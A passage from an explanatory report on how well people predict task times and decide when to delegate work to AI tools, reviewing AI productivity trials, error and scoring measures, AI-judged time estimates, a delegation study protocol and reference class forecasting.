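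In an earlier trial of GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, developers may instead have underestimated how much the tool sped up their work. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) reports that freelance developers with Copilot finished a small, self-contained task 56% faster than those without it, but estimated their gain at only about 35%. The interval for the measured effect ran from 21% to 89%, so their estimate might have been right, but the trial gives no sign that they were too optimistic.

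*Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* suggests that task complexity could explain the contrast. The freelancers had to write a simple web server, which was probably similar to many examples in the AI's training data. People may expect AI to help about equally with different kinds of task, and so underestimate it when it suits the task very well and overestimate it when it doesn't. Two trials with different people, tools and questions are not enough to show this.

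Other results look contradictory only because they measure different things. *Vibe Coding* (2026) cites METR's slowdown alongside a field experiment with 4,867 developers, in which those with access to an AI assistant completed 26% more tasks a week. Developers could complete more tasks by working faster, choosing smaller tasks or working longer, so the increase can't show whether they had correctly predicted how much time AI would save them on any one task.

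### Measurements from late 2026

Two studies from November 2026 compared how much people get done with newer and older models. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot experiment in which participants had eight hours to make a program for training an AI model run faster. Participants with Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match the eight-hour results of those with the older Claude Opus 4.6. Everyone had the same task and the researchers assigned the models at random, so participants could not hold back the tasks that suited AI best.

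*Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) found almost no benefit from a better model. In June 2026, a US export directive cut off access to Fable 5 for 19 days, and most of its users switched to Opus 4.8. Hua followed 297 of them on GitHub, a website where developers share code, and measured the share of their *pull requests* (proposed changes to a project's code) that were accepted within a week. That share was 1.4 percentage points higher when Fable 5 was available, with an interval from −1.4 to +4.3.

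The two results are compatible. Hua's developers lost a smaller advantage, since Opus 4.8 is newer than the model in METR's pilot. Acceptance is also a poor measure of time saved, because a developer who finished the same work in half the time would have the same acceptance rate. That rate had little room to improve, as projects were already accepting more than 90% of these developers' changes. In a sample of 2,019 pull requests, the developer who wrote the change had also accepted it 95% of the time. Neither study compared AI with no AI, so they don't show how much time either model saves over working by hand.

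Savings on one person's part of a job can also disappear later in the process. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026), which used records from 718 companies, found that AI raised coding productivity but software output didn't rise to match. When developers used AI agents, colleagues took longer to review each change, wrote more comments and sent more changes back. A developer can therefore be right that AI saved her two hours, even if her employer saved only one because a reviewer spent an extra hour checking her code.

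### Are professionals now delegating too little?

AI has improved quickly, so people who formed their opinion of it a year ago may now expect too little. Someone who tried it on a large, old project in early 2025 and gave up may have been right to do so, but they won't know whether that is still the right choice unless they try again.

There is little evidence that this happens. In METR's survey, its own staff reported smaller gains in value than any other group. METR suggests that they may be giving too much weight to its earlier findings about exaggerated savings, which would be a case of beliefs lagging behind the tools. But it leans towards the view that knowing about those findings made the staff's answers more accurate. They may also do work that AI helps with less. The survey did not measure anyone's actual gain, so it can't show which explanation is right.

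The choices of Hua's developers are just as hard to interpret. In the three days before the directive, 82% of their pull requests named Fable 5, but only 27% did in the two weeks after Fable 5 came back. They may have been slow to return to a better tool out of habit, like the players who stuck with their existing reminder strategy. Or they may have tried Fable 5 on everything while it was new, then decided that a weaker model was good enough for most of their work. They were choosing between two AI models, so those who stayed with the weaker one were still delegating.

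Keeping a task isn't always a sign of outdated beliefs. In November 2026, the research group Epoch AI tested six models, including two of the strongest available, on tasks from its own work. Hong reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. This doesn't prove that Epoch's staff should keep those tasks, because a draft below that standard can still save time if it is quick to check and fix, as the break-even calculation for GDPval showed.

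To find under-delegation, researchers would have to take the tasks people choose to do by hand and have them do a random half with AI. METR's trials did not do this, because developers could always decline to use AI. When they declined, nobody learned whether AI would have been faster.

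## How can the accuracy of estimates and of delegation decisions be measured?

People can check their time estimates by writing down predictions and timing the work, although the results can vary greatly depending on how they summarize the record. Delegation decisions are harder to check because nobody can observe how long a task would have taken by the other method. Researchers therefore have to assign the method at random and compare averages over many tasks.

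### Six tasks and four measures

Suppose someone predicts how long six tasks will take and then times them.

| Predicted minutes | Actual minutes | Actual ÷ predicted |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 0.80 |
| 20 | 25 | 1.25 |
| 30 | 30 | 1.00 |
| 60 | 90 | 1.50 |
| 90 | 80 | 0.89 |
| 120 | 240 | 2.00 |

The *median ratio* is 1.125, halfway between the two middle ratios of 1.00 and 1.25, so an ordinary task runs about an eighth over its prediction. Because one extreme task hardly affects the median, it is a poor guide to planning a whole week, when extreme tasks matter most.

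For planning, the *ratio of totals* is more useful. The six tasks took 473 minutes instead of the predicted 330, a ratio of 1.43. Most of the overrun came from the last task, and without it the ratio would be 1.11.

The *geometric mean* of the ratios is 1.18. It gives every task the same weight, whatever its length, and it is the factor by which the person should multiply their predictions to remove the average proportional bias. With $\hat{t}_i$ for the predicted time of task $i$, $t_i$ for the actual time and $n$ for the number of tasks, it is

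$$\exp\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln\frac{t_i}{\hat{t}_i}\right)$$

The logarithms are there because ordinary averages of ratios can contradict each other. If one task takes twice as long as predicted and another takes half as long, the ratios of actual to predicted time are 2 and 0.5. Their average is 1.25, which suggests tasks run over by 25%. But dividing predicted time by actual time also gives an average of 1.25, which suggests the predictions are 25% too long. Logarithms treat doubling and halving as equal and opposite, so the geometric mean is 1 either way.

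None of these three measures shows how far off a single prediction is likely to be. Averaging the absolute values of the logarithms gives a *typical error* of a factor of 1.32. With an error of that size, a task predicted to take one hour takes either 79 minutes or 45.

Removing the bias doesn't necessarily reduce the typical error. If the person multiplied all six predictions by 1.18, three would get better and three would get worse by the same factor, and the typical error would still be 1.32. Multiplying by 1.43 would correct the total but make four of the six predictions too long.

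Six tasks are also too few to show that this person is biased at all. The 95% confidence interval for the geometric mean is about 0.82 to 1.69, so they might normally overestimate and have had an unlucky week.

### Matching the measure to the estimate

Jørgensen (2019), in *Evaluating probabilistic software development effort estimates*, recommends choosing an error measure that fits what the estimate means. The commuter in the first section most often drove for about 30 minutes, with a median of 37 and a mean of 40. An estimate of 37 gives the smallest average absolute error, and 40 gives the smallest average squared error. An estimate of 30 is within a minute or two of the actual time more often than either of the others. If a researcher asks for the most likely time and then measures the average error, a driver who correctly answers 30 will look too optimistic.

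Some measures of bias score a biased estimate as better than an unbiased one. Jørgensen (2022), in *Measurement of software development effort estimation bias*, shows this for a common measure, the overrun divided by the actual time. If a task is equally likely to take 60 or 120 minutes, an estimate of 90 matches the mean exactly. But the measure gives −50% when the task takes 60 minutes and +25% when it takes 120, and the average of −12.5% makes the estimate look too pessimistic. An estimate of 80 would average zero and appear unbiased, even though it is 10 minutes below the mean.

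### Prediction intervals

A person can show how sure they are by giving an interval, such as "I'm 90% sure it will take between 40 and 90 minutes". The *hit rate* is the share of intervals that contain the actual time. For 90% intervals, it should be about 90% over many tasks.

Intervals can have a good hit rate without being useful. If 90% of a company's projects take less than 1,000 hours, a manager who says "90% sure it will take under 1,000 hours" about every project is perfectly calibrated, but these estimates don't help anyone tell a small project from a large one. Researchers therefore also measure how wide the intervals are and whether people give wider ones for the tasks they misjudge most.

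Software professionals usually give intervals that are much too narrow. In *Better Sure than Safe?*, Jørgensen, Teigen and Moløkken asked 20 professionals to estimate the work in a past project that had taken about 2,400 hours. They also looked at three real software projects and 13 student projects in which people had given a minimum and a maximum for each part of the work.

| Who gave the intervals | Intended confidence | Intervals containing the outcome |
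|---|---|---|
| 20 professionals, individually | 90% | 10% |
| The same professionals in five teams | 90% | 40% |
| Three professional projects | "very unlikely" to fall outside | 21%, 33% and 44% |
| 13 student projects | 90% | 62% on average |

The 10% figure is less reliable than it looks, because all 20 intervals were for the same project. Unusually bad luck on that project could have made even well-calibrated people miss together, although its leader recalled no exceptional problems. The three professional projects avoid this weakness because they cover 49 separate activities, but nobody had told those developers to aim for exactly 90%. In the data that Jørgensen analysed in 2019, 14 professionals gave explicit 90% intervals for 30 maintenance tasks each, and about 66% of the intervals contained the outcome. Together these results are good evidence of overconfidence, though its degree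 varies a lot.

People may not know how wide a 90% interval should be. Jørgensen and colleagues asked 105 students to give an interval estimate for a programming task. Each of four groups used a different confidence level: 50%, 75%, 90% or 99%. The median width was 0.8 times the estimate in the 50% group and 0.7 times in the other three. If the 50% intervals were right, the 99% intervals should have been almost four times as wide as those.

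Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen think people are often ignorant of confidence levels rather than overconfident. People seem to give a fairly low time and a fairly high one, whatever percentage the researcher asks for. For typical software work, these intervals contain the outcome roughly 50–70% of the time, so the same people could look badly overconfident if asked for 90% intervals and well calibrated if asked for 50% intervals.

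Narrow intervals can also make people look competent. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen describe a study in which software managers compared two developers who had both given 90% intervals. One developer's intervals were wide and had a hit rate of 80%, while the other's were narrow and had a hit rate of 60%. Most managers preferred the second developer and thought he or she knew more about the task.

Estimating well is a different skill from knowing how accurate one's estimates are. One of the 14 professionals had a smaller average error than the group, but only 10% of this person's 90% intervals contained the outcome.

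### Scoring rules that reward honesty

A score for forecasts is *proper* if people expect to do best by reporting what they believe. The best-known example is the Brier score, a penalty of $(p-x)^2$, where $p$ is the stated probability and $x$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If the office worker believes she has a 70% chance of finishing within the hour, her expected penalty is 0.21 if she says 70%, 0.25 if she says 50% and 0.30 if she says 100%.

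Without the square, she could lower her expected penalty by exaggerating. It would be 0.42 if she said 70% but only 0.30 if she said 100%.

A score for interval estimates has to penalize width as well as misses, or people could do well by always giving very wide intervals. One proper score for a 90% interval, where lower is better, adds its width to 20 times the distance by which the outcome falls outside it. An interval of 30 to 60 minutes scores 30 if the task takes 50 minutes, but 230 if it takes 70. An interval of 20 to 100 minutes scores 80 in both cases, so it is the safer choice for someone who thinks 70 minutes is quite possible.

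METR's 2025 trial shows how a small change can make a score improper. Becker and colleagues offered most of the outside experts up to $50 for predicting how the developers' time without AI would compare with their time with it. If $r$ is the true ratio and $\hat{r}$ the prediction, the payment in dollars was

$$\max\left(0,\; 50\left(1-(r-\hat{r})^2\right)\right)$$

Because the payment never falls below zero, it can reward experts for predicting something other than their honest average. Squared error alone would reward the average, but with this floor an expert loses nothing more once the error exceeds 1. Suppose an expert thinks there is an 80% chance that the ratio is 1.2 and a 20% chance that it is 4, which gives an average of 1.76. Predicting 1.76 would earn an expected $27, while predicting 1.2 would earn an expected $40.

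Becker and colleagues acknowledge that their scoring rule is improper and say they chose it for simplicity. It probably did little harm, because it only distorts the answers of experts who think an error larger than 1 is reasonably likely. It is also much better than a rule that experts don't understand.

Paying people for accurate predictions of their own work creates a different problem, because they can slow down to match their prediction. Someone who has predicted 60 minutes and finishes in 45 can spend another 15 checking the spelling.

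### A false effect of task size

Studies often ask whether people underestimate large tasks more than small ones, and the answer can depend entirely on how the researcher defines "large". Suppose four tasks are really the same size and would take an hour on average. By chance, two predictions are 50 minutes and two are 70, and the actual times vary in the same way:

| | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|
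| Task A | 50 | 50 |
| Task B | 50 | 70 |
| Task C | 70 | 50 |
| Task D | 70 | 70 |

All four tasks are the same size, so any difference the researcher finds between large and small tasks is spurious. If the researcher classes the tasks that took 70 minutes as large, their average prediction is 60 minutes, so people seem to underestimate large tasks and overestimate small ones. Classing the tasks predicted to take 70 minutes as large reverses the apparent pattern, because those tasks took 60 minutes on average.

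Jørgensen, Halkjelsvik and Kitchenham, in *How Does Project Size Affect Cost Estimation Error?*, found that cost overruns rose with project size in studies that defined size by actual cost, and fell or stayed the same in studies that defined it by estimated cost. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen's book makes the same comparison across 13 studies. Seven of them defined size by actual time or cost, and all seven found that people underestimated larger tasks more.

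Setting the size of each task in advance, as in the paper-counting experiment, avoids the problem. Sorting the tasks by the average of predicted and actual time would also work in the example, but only because the two kinds of chance variation are equally large there, which may not be true in real data.

### Missing tasks and unreliable times

Large errors can have causes other than poor estimating skill, including uncertainty that nobody could have removed, the choice of which projects go ahead, and mistakes in the recorded costs (Jørgensen, 2025, *Analyzing and interpreting software development cost estimation error*).

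Selection is hard to correct afterwards because the missing tasks have no recorded times. Tasks that someone never started, or that METR's developers held back, may differ from the rest in the quantity being measured. The best precaution is to collect predictions for every task before anyone decides which ones to do, so that the researcher can at least check whether the missing tasks had unusual predictions.

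Unfinished tasks should stay in the data. Suppose the study had followed each of the six tasks for only three hours. The researcher would know that the last task took more than 1.5 times as long as predicted, which is enough to calculate the correct median ratio of 1.125. Dropping that task would lower the median to 1.00 and the ratio of totals from 1.43 to 1.11.

Self-reported times are often rounded guesses. Shape of Code's *When task time measurements are not reported by developers* (2025) examined logs of 144 developers using a programming tool and found none of the clustering at round numbers that is common when people report their own times. Rounding hardly affects a four-hour task, but if someone reports the eight-minute task in the example as 10 minutes, a 25% overestimate goes unrecorded.

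Logs can also mismeasure how long tasks take. In the same analysis, task boundaries mostly had to be guessed, and any gap of more than 10 minutes counted as the end of a task. A developer who spent 15 minutes thinking or reading on paper would seem to have done two short tasks instead of one long one. Becker and colleagues combined both methods by comparing developers' reported times with screen recordings. When they analysed how developers spent their time, they excluded recordings that differed from the reported time by more than 20%.

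AI agents make timing even harder, because people can do other work while an agent runs. METR (2026) tried to solve this by counting the 10-minute periods in which a person typed at least one message to Claude Code. It counted each period only once, even if several agents were running, so an hour spent supervising three agents didn't count as three hours. But this method counts a ten-second message as 10 minutes, and it may miss 20 minutes spent reading an agent's code without typing.

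People may also do better or more extensive work with one method than with the other. In METR's later experiment, some developers reported differences in code quality and in how many tests or how much documentation they wrote. If a tool saves someone 10 minutes but the result needs 15 minutes of repairs a week later, timing only the original task will give a false saving. It helps to agree beforehand on what counts as finished and to include later repairs in the total. Becker and colleagues included the time developers spent revising their code after a colleague reviewed it.

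### Comparing designs

No design avoids all of these problems. The table compares the main choices.

| Design | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Some people predict and others do the tasks | Predicting can't change how people work | Shows only the average error |
| The same people predict and do the tasks | Shows each person's errors | People may work towards their predictions |
| Random choice of method for each task | Compares people with themselves | People may hold back tasks |
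| Random choice of method for each person | People don't have to switch methods | Differences between people add noise |
| Everyone gets the same tasks | Nobody can hold back a task | The tasks may not resemble people's own work |

Yu and colleagues mostly had separate groups predict and do the work, so their results can't show whether the people who expected the largest savings were the ones who got them. This matters for judging whether such predictions are useful. Becker and colleagues had the same developers do both, so they could calculate how well predicted times tracked actual ones.

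Randomizing the method for each task requires fewer people than randomizing it for each person, because every worker uses both methods. If eight of 16 developers were given AI and the other eight were not, one group could easily be faster simply because it had faster developers. METR has considered assigning AI by developer in future studies because developers would have less reason to hold back particular tasks, but it expects that more of them would refuse to take part.

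People can predict how long the same task will take by hand and with a tool, but once they have done it one way, they can't do it afresh the other way. A researcher can instead give each person two similar tasks, varying across people which task is done with the tool and which method comes first. Skills may still carry over from the first task to the second. For example, someone who has just seen a chatbot write a good spreadsheet formula may write the next one faster by hand.

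People decide whether to delegate based on what they expect beforehand, so a study of delegation needs to collect predictions. Recollections show whether people would learn from the experience. Asking only afterwards confuses the two, because a person who says "I knew it would save time" may have changed their mind while working.

Researchers must also decide whether participants in a trial may use the tool or have to use it. METR's trials measured the effect of allowing AI, which an employer needs to know when deciding whether to buy the tool. Researchers need times from people who actually used the tool on a particular kind of task to find out whether a person was right to delegate it.

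### Can AI models estimate how long people would have taken?

Timing people as they work without AI is expensive, so some researchers ask an AI model to estimate how long a person would have taken. These estimates distinguish long tasks from short ones fairly well, but they are much less reliable for measuring how much time AI saves.

Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025) applied this method to 100,000 conversations with Claude, the company's AI model. Claude estimated that the tasks would have taken about 90 minutes on average without AI, and that using AI reduced the time by about 80%. The times with AI were also Claude's estimates, and they left out any work people did outside the conversation, such as checking the answers.

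Anthropic tested the estimates of unaided time against recorded times for 1,000 software tasks. The table shows how closely two sets of estimates followed the recorded times, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

| | Correlation of rankings | Correlation of log times |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.44 | 0.46 |

Claude did respectably given that it saw only each task's title and description, while the developers knew the project. But it overestimated short tasks and underestimated long ones, so its estimates understate the differences between kinds of work. The correlations also can't show whether the estimates are right on average. If a model estimated every task at twice its true length, its estimates would correlate perfectly with the true times, but a tool that saves no time would appear to cut the time in half.

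Rewording the instructions to Claude changed its estimates little, with correlations of 0.89 to 0.93 between versions. This shows that the estimates are consistent, but they could still be inaccurate.

METR used a similar judge on 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from seven of its staff. It estimated that their tasks would have taken between 1.5 and 13 times as long without AI, depending on the staff member, and treats these figures as rough upper limits. In a check on 34 transcripts, the judge's estimates were typically within a factor of two or three of a person's, and most were longer. The person's figures were also estimates, not measured times, so both sets of estimates could contain the same errors.

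An error of that size can make a slowdown look like a small saving. If the judge estimates that a task would have taken 1.5 times as long without AI, but the true figure is half that, AI slowed the person down. The method can probably distinguish a tenfold speedup on these tasks from no speedup, but it couldn't have shown whether METR's developers were 20% faster or 20% slower. When METR asked several staff members how much faster they had been on a given day, all gave lower figures than the judge.

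Epoch AI had three AI models estimate how long an engineer would need, without AI, to make each of 7,524 changes to the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. It then added up the estimates for each of 41 main contributors on each day they worked. In the second quarter of 2026, the total was at least 24 hours on 8% of these days, compared with 2% a year earlier.

The models agreed closely on which changes were larger, with correlations of 0.95 to 0.98, but not on how long each change would take. For the median change, the highest of the three estimates was 2.5 times the lowest. Epoch AI had no measured times, so it couldn't tell which model was closest, and it warns that METR's check doesn't apply to these estimates because METR's judges saw different information. If the estimates were double the true times, the 8% of days would each contain at least 12 hours of work, which a determined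 engineer could do without AI.

A constant error of that kind wouldn't explain why the share rose. But the share could have risen partly because AI writes longer code than a person would, if the judges mistake the extra length for extra work. Engineers may also have used AI to build things they would never have built by hand. Epoch AI therefore treats its figures as an upper limit on the time saved.

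AI judges are even less suited to measuring under-delegation. Transcripts only cover tasks that people gave to AI, so they omit the tasks people should have delegated but didn't. A judge could estimate how long those tasks would take with AI, but nobody seems to have tested whether such estimates are accurate.

### A protocol for delegation decisions

A study that measures both over- and under-delegation could work as follows:

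1. People list their tasks, or the researcher supplies them, and both agree on what counts as finished.
2. For each task, people predict their own time and their assisted time, and say which method they would choose. The researcher should ask for the average time over many similar tasks, because the analysis compares averages.
3. A coin flip decides whether they do the task alone or with the tool. If it selects the tool, they have to use it.
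4. People record all the time they spend, including writing instructions, waiting when they can't do anything else, checking, repairing and starting again after a failure.
5. Someone who doesn't know which method they used rates the quality of the result.
6. The researcher groups similar tasks by the method people would have chosen, and compares the average times within each group.

The coin flip must come after the predictions and apply to all the tasks, including those that people are sure they should do by hand. Otherwise the study can't detect under-delegation.

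The table shows invented results for 400 tasks, half of them short questions and half long documents. The savings are averages in minutes per task.

| Task and preferred method | Tasks | Predicted saving | Measured saving | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short, would use the tool | 100 | 4 | −2 | +6 |
| Short, would work alone | 100 | −1 | −3 | +2 |
| Long, would use the tool | 120 | 30 | 20 | +10 |
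| Long, would work alone | 80 | −10 | 10 | −20 |

Across all 400 tasks, people predicted an average saving of 7.75 minutes, and the measured average was 6.75. These averages are close because errors in opposite directions largely cancelled out. People preferred the slower method for 180 of the tasks, which a study reporting only the averages would miss. They would have over-delegated the 100 short tasks in the first row and under-delegated the 80 long ones in the last.

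These people therefore over-delegate 25% of all tasks and under-delegate 20%. Over-delegation is more common but wastes only 100 × 2 = 200 minutes, while under-delegation wastes 80 × 10 = 800 minutes. Most of their training should probably cover long documents, even though they make more mistakes on short questions.

The overestimate of the tool's savings was largest for the 120 long tasks in the third row, but it did no harm because the tool was faster.

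These rates classify tasks by group average, because the researcher never sees how long the same task takes both with and without the tool. If the tool saved 30 minutes on half of the long tasks in the last row and added 10 minutes to the other half, the average saving would still be 10 minutes. All 80 tasks would count as under-delegation, even though people would have been right to keep 40 of them. Using smaller groups of more similar tasks reduces this problem but makes the averages less certain.

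Chance can also make people's choices look worse than they are. If two methods are equally fast for a group, one will still look faster in the data, and everyone who preferred the other will seem to have lost time. Researchers can avoid this by using half of the tasks to decide which method is faster for each group, and the other half to measure how much time the wrong choice wastes.

People may not do what they say they would, as Yu and colleagues found when they gave people a chatbot to use. A larger study could add a third group who choose freely, much as the reminder game mixes free choices with rounds in which players must use one method. Researchers should also ask participants how much effort each task took, since some of the people who chose the slower method may have known it was slower.

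## What makes estimates and delegation decisions more accurate?

People judge their own ability better after they write down predictions and see the results, and in two of three experiments this also improved their choices about when to use reminders. Time estimates improve when people start from measured times for similar tasks. Several other methods work mainly by making estimates longer, which helps only if the estimates were too short. Nobody seems to have tested whether any of these methods helps people decide when a tool will save them time.

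### Five rounds of prediction and feedback

Ngai and Gilbert tested a training exercise that takes a few minutes, using a shortened version of the reminder game. In their first experiment, 164 people practised five rounds from memory. Before each round, half predicted what percentage of the special circles they would get right. Afterwards, the screen showed their prediction, their score, and whether they had underestimated or overestimated themselves. The other half practised without predictions or feedback. Everyone then played the game itself, with a £1 bonus for those who scored in the top half.

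| | No feedback | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score from memory | 47.2% | 58.6% |
| Actual score from memory | 65.1% | 69.6% |
| Average absolute error in expected score | 26.1 points | 16.4 points |
| Average reminder bias | 1.60 | 0.81 |
| Average absolute reminder bias | 2.30 | 1.91 |

Feedback halved reminder bias, the gap between the offer at which a player should switch to reminders and the offer at which they actually switch. Both groups still underrated their memory and used too many reminders.

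The second experiment, with 416 people, tested which parts of the training matter. One group only practised. Another also made predictions, a third made predictions and saw their scores, and the last received the full training.

| Training | Absolute error in expected score | Reminder bias | Absolute reminder bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice only | 25.4 points | 0.79 | 2.42 |
| Predictions | 28.2 points | 0.71 | 2.29 |
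| Predictions and scores | 17.5 points | 0.38 | 1.86 |
| Predictions, scores and "you overestimated" or "you underestimated" | 19.4 points | 1.13 | 1.99 |

People improved when they made predictions and then saw their scores, but not when they only made predictions. Also telling them whether they had predicted too high or too low added nothing, presumably because they could already see that. No group saw scores without making predictions, so the experiment can't show whether the predictions were necessary.

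The training reduced the absolute reminder bias but not the signed bias, which Ngai and Gilbert had chosen as their main measure before collecting the data. This can happen when people err in both directions. If one player uses reminders three points too readily and another three points too reluctantly, their average bias is zero, and it stays zero if training reduces each error to one point. The untrained players in the second experiment were more evenly divided between the two errors than those in the first, so there was less average bias to remove.

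This is a reasonable explanation, but the evidence for better choices is weaker than the evidence for better self-knowledge. Ngai and Gilbert had not planned the analysis of absolute bias, and they used one-sided tests, which can detect only an improvement. With ordinary two-sided tests, the difference in absolute reminder bias between full training and no training would fall just short of significance in the second experiment and further short in the first. The group that saw scores without the extra comment would still have done significantly better than the untrained group.

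The second experiment also gives a reason to write predictions down. When Ngai and Gilbert asked players at the end what score they had originally expected, the players' answers had moved towards their actual scores. Someone who checks a prediction from memory will therefore tend to think it was more accurate than it was.

### Better self-knowledge without better choices

*The effect of metacognitive training on confidence and strategic reminder setting* describes an earlier experiment by Engeler and Gilbert (2020), in which similar training made people's confidence more accurate but didn't improve their choices. The 116 players did nine training rounds, five from memory and four with reminders. Untrained players underrated their memory by an average of 14.6 percentage points, and trained players by only 0.8. But the trained players still used too many reminders, with an average reminder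 bias of 1.64, compared with 1.16 for untrained players.

Engeler and Gilbert suggest that people wanted to avoid the effort of remembering. Everyone received $7.50 however well they played, so they had little reason to make that effort. Ngai and Gilbert added the bonus for this reason and also changed the game to measure bias more sensitively. Either change could explain why their training worked better. Chance may have contributed too, because the 2020 experiment was smaller. Researchers would have to give the same training with and without a bonus to find out whether pay made the difference.

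If effort is the explanation, the trained players in 2020 may have knowingly chosen the easier method. Training can correct people's beliefs about the two methods, but it won't make them care more about points or minutes than about saving effort.

Advising people which method to use may work better than training them to judge their memory. In an experiment that Engeler and Gilbert cite, players were told before each choice whether memory or reminders would probably earn them more, and their bias towards reminders disappeared. Outside a game, though, somebody would have to measure how well each method works before giving such advice.

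How often people get feedback may also matter. Ngai and Gilbert cite a study in which people received feedback only once, between two blocks of a test, and their later self-estimates improved in just one of four areas of ability. In Ngai and Gilbert's own training, people received feedback within seconds, on the same task they were about to do. It is unknown whether that feedback would still help a month later or with a different task.

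### Learning how accurate a tool is

People also need feedback on the tool, and they respond to it slowly. In the experiment by Biswas and colleagues, the AI was right 30% of the time when checking grammar, 60% when planning travel and 90% when answering questions about images. People did ten rounds of each task, and after every round they saw the AI's answer and the correct one, even if they had chosen to answer themselves. They therefore had better information than most users of AI, who learn nothing about the tool from the tasks they do themselves.

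Bayes' rule says how far one result should move a belief. If someone's belief $b$ about the AI's accuracy is worth as much as $n$ earlier observations, and the next result $x$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the new belief should be

$$b + \frac{x - b}{n + 1}$$

Suppose a person thinks the AI is right half the time, and is as sure of this as if they had seen it get two out of four answers right. One more correct answer should raise their estimate from 50% to 60%. People in the experiment typically moved about half that far, which in this example would be to 55%. Biswas and colleagues worked out how firmly each person held their belief by asking how much one success or failure would change it, so the benchmark accounted for differences in how certain people were at the start.

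The results imply that a 10-point rise in someone's estimate of the AI's accuracy increased the odds of delegating by about 21%, while a 10-point rise in self-confidence reduced them by about 14%. A person who is slow to notice that a tool has improved will therefore probably be slow to use it.

A written tally, such as "eight of the last ten were right", might help because it doesn't depend on how strongly each success registered at the time. Biswas and colleagues suggest that AI products could show users a separate tally for each kind of task, so that a good score in one doesn't raise expectations in another. They didn't test this. Feedback about a tool may also fail to change behaviour. The people sorting photographs delegated almost equally often whether or not they saw the AI's results.

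The experiments on reminders and AI accuracy all concern the chance of being right. The closest evidence on time estimates is that students predicted more accurately when researchers told them how long an earlier task had taken. People who use a tool don't get that information unless somebody times the work. When Yu and colleagues told people to start with a chatbot, those people came away with a slightly better opinion of its speed, even though it was slower on the tasks they did.

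### Starting from the record of similar tasks

*Reference class forecasting* turns the outside view into a procedure, and planners use it mainly for large construction projects. They choose a group of similar past projects, find out how the results varied, and estimate where the new project is likely to fall in that range. According to *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (2013), this means moving their best guess towards the group's average and widening the range around it to match the group's. The planners don't need to predict what specifically will go wrong.

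Using past errors to adjust an estimate can work for small tasks too. The six tasks in the previous section took between 0.8 and 2 times as long as predicted, and five took at most 1.5 times as long. If the same person expects the next task to take 60 minutes, they could allow 90 to be fairly sure of finishing. Six tasks are too few to rely on, but 30 would give a useful range.

The best-known evidence comes from the UK, where the Treasury made the method compulsory for major public projects in 2003. Park (2021), in *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment*, found that the average cost overrun fell from 38% before the change to 5% after. To check whether some other improvement, such as better construction technology, could explain the drop, Park compared the British projects with American ones that had not used the method. The UK exceeded its target for the share of projects finished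 within budget by 12%, while the US missed it by 17%.

The comparison has weaknesses. The records of the older British projects no longer existed, so the 38% comes from an earlier Treasury review rather than Park's own data. Park also lists the objection that money set aside for problems tends to get spent, so a smaller overrun can mean that people spent a bigger budget. The same could happen with time, if a person who allows 90 minutes for an hour's work slows down to fill them. Planners may also start with lower estimates if they know somebody will raise them.

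*Reference class forecasting*, by Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues, reviews 61 articles on the method. Most of the comparisons it describes favour the method. But in one set of Turkish building projects, the method was the most accurate only in the early stages, and statistical models did better once the design was finished. A study of Icelandic transport projects found no clear reason to adopt it, perhaps because estimates were already quite accurate. Some critics argue that overruns come more from complexity and ordinary error than from optimism, and that the method corrects the total without explaining what went wrong.

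Some projects overrun even the corrected figure. Planners expected a tram line in Edinburgh to cost £320 million, and reference class forecasting suggested that £400 million would give an 80% chance of staying within budget. The line cost about £628 million in the same prices. The reviewers who made the correction had warned that it was probably too low for a project at such an early stage. *The Processes of Public Megaproject Cost Estimation* describes a Danish project costing 23.6 billion kroner that also missed its objectives despite using the method. Single failures like these are weak evidence against the method, since one project in five should exceed a budget that has an 80% chance of being enough.

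Choosing the comparison group is often the hardest part. Even a very similar task can mislead, because it may have gone unusually well. One government organization based its forecast for a software project on a similar project that had an exceptionally skilled team, and the new project ran far over the forecast. A simple remedy is to average the closest case with the usual result. If the last report for a client took eight hours and reports normally take five, a reasonable prediction is six and a half. Wiese and colleagues think people can seldom find a suitable group, though this should be less of a problem for the repetitive tasks that people consider giving to a tool.

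When there is no record of how long similar jobs took, a person can time the start of the job and estimate the rest from that. If the first three of 40 pages take six minutes to check, the whole document will probably take about 80 minutes. Simple calculations like this are hard to improve on. In 97 comparisons from other areas of forecasting, complex models had 27% larger errors on average than simple ones.

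### Listing the parts and adding them up

Thinking about the parts of a job usually makes people expect it to take longer. In one experiment, people predicted that formatting a document would take about eight and a half minutes, but those reminded of details such as italics and special characters predicted about 13. Project estimates made with a checklist were 10% too low on average, compared with 38% for those made without one, although the teams that used checklists may have been more careful in other ways too.

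People can also estimate each part separately and add the estimates. Two experiments with office work compared this with estimating several tasks as a whole. The table gives one figure for each of the two groups in each experiment.

| | Estimated as a whole | Estimated in parts |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 2% and 5% too high | 9% and 10% too high |
| Second experiment | 13% and 26% too low | 0% and 8% too low |

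In both experiments, people gave higher estimates when they added up the parts. This made the estimates more accurate in the second experiment, where people had been too optimistic, and less accurate in the first, where they had not. In a study of software development, estimates made in parts were also higher on average but less accurate than estimates of whole tasks. A likely reason is that dividing a job turns it into small tasks, which people tend to overestimate, or at least underestimate less than large ones.

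The total can still be too low if people leave something out, or if they add up the most likely time for each part instead of the average. The commuter's drive in the first section most often took 30 minutes but averaged 40. Ten drives would therefore take about 400 minutes, but adding up ten most likely times gives only 300. People who estimate in parts should use an average for each part and add time for anything they may have left out.

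Wiese and colleagues note that detailed plans sometimes make people more optimistic about when they will finish, perhaps because a clear series of steps leaves out interruptions. Asking people to think of problems has had mixed results. Asking them to name many risks can even lower their estimates, because people who struggle to think of a twelfth may conclude that the project is safe.

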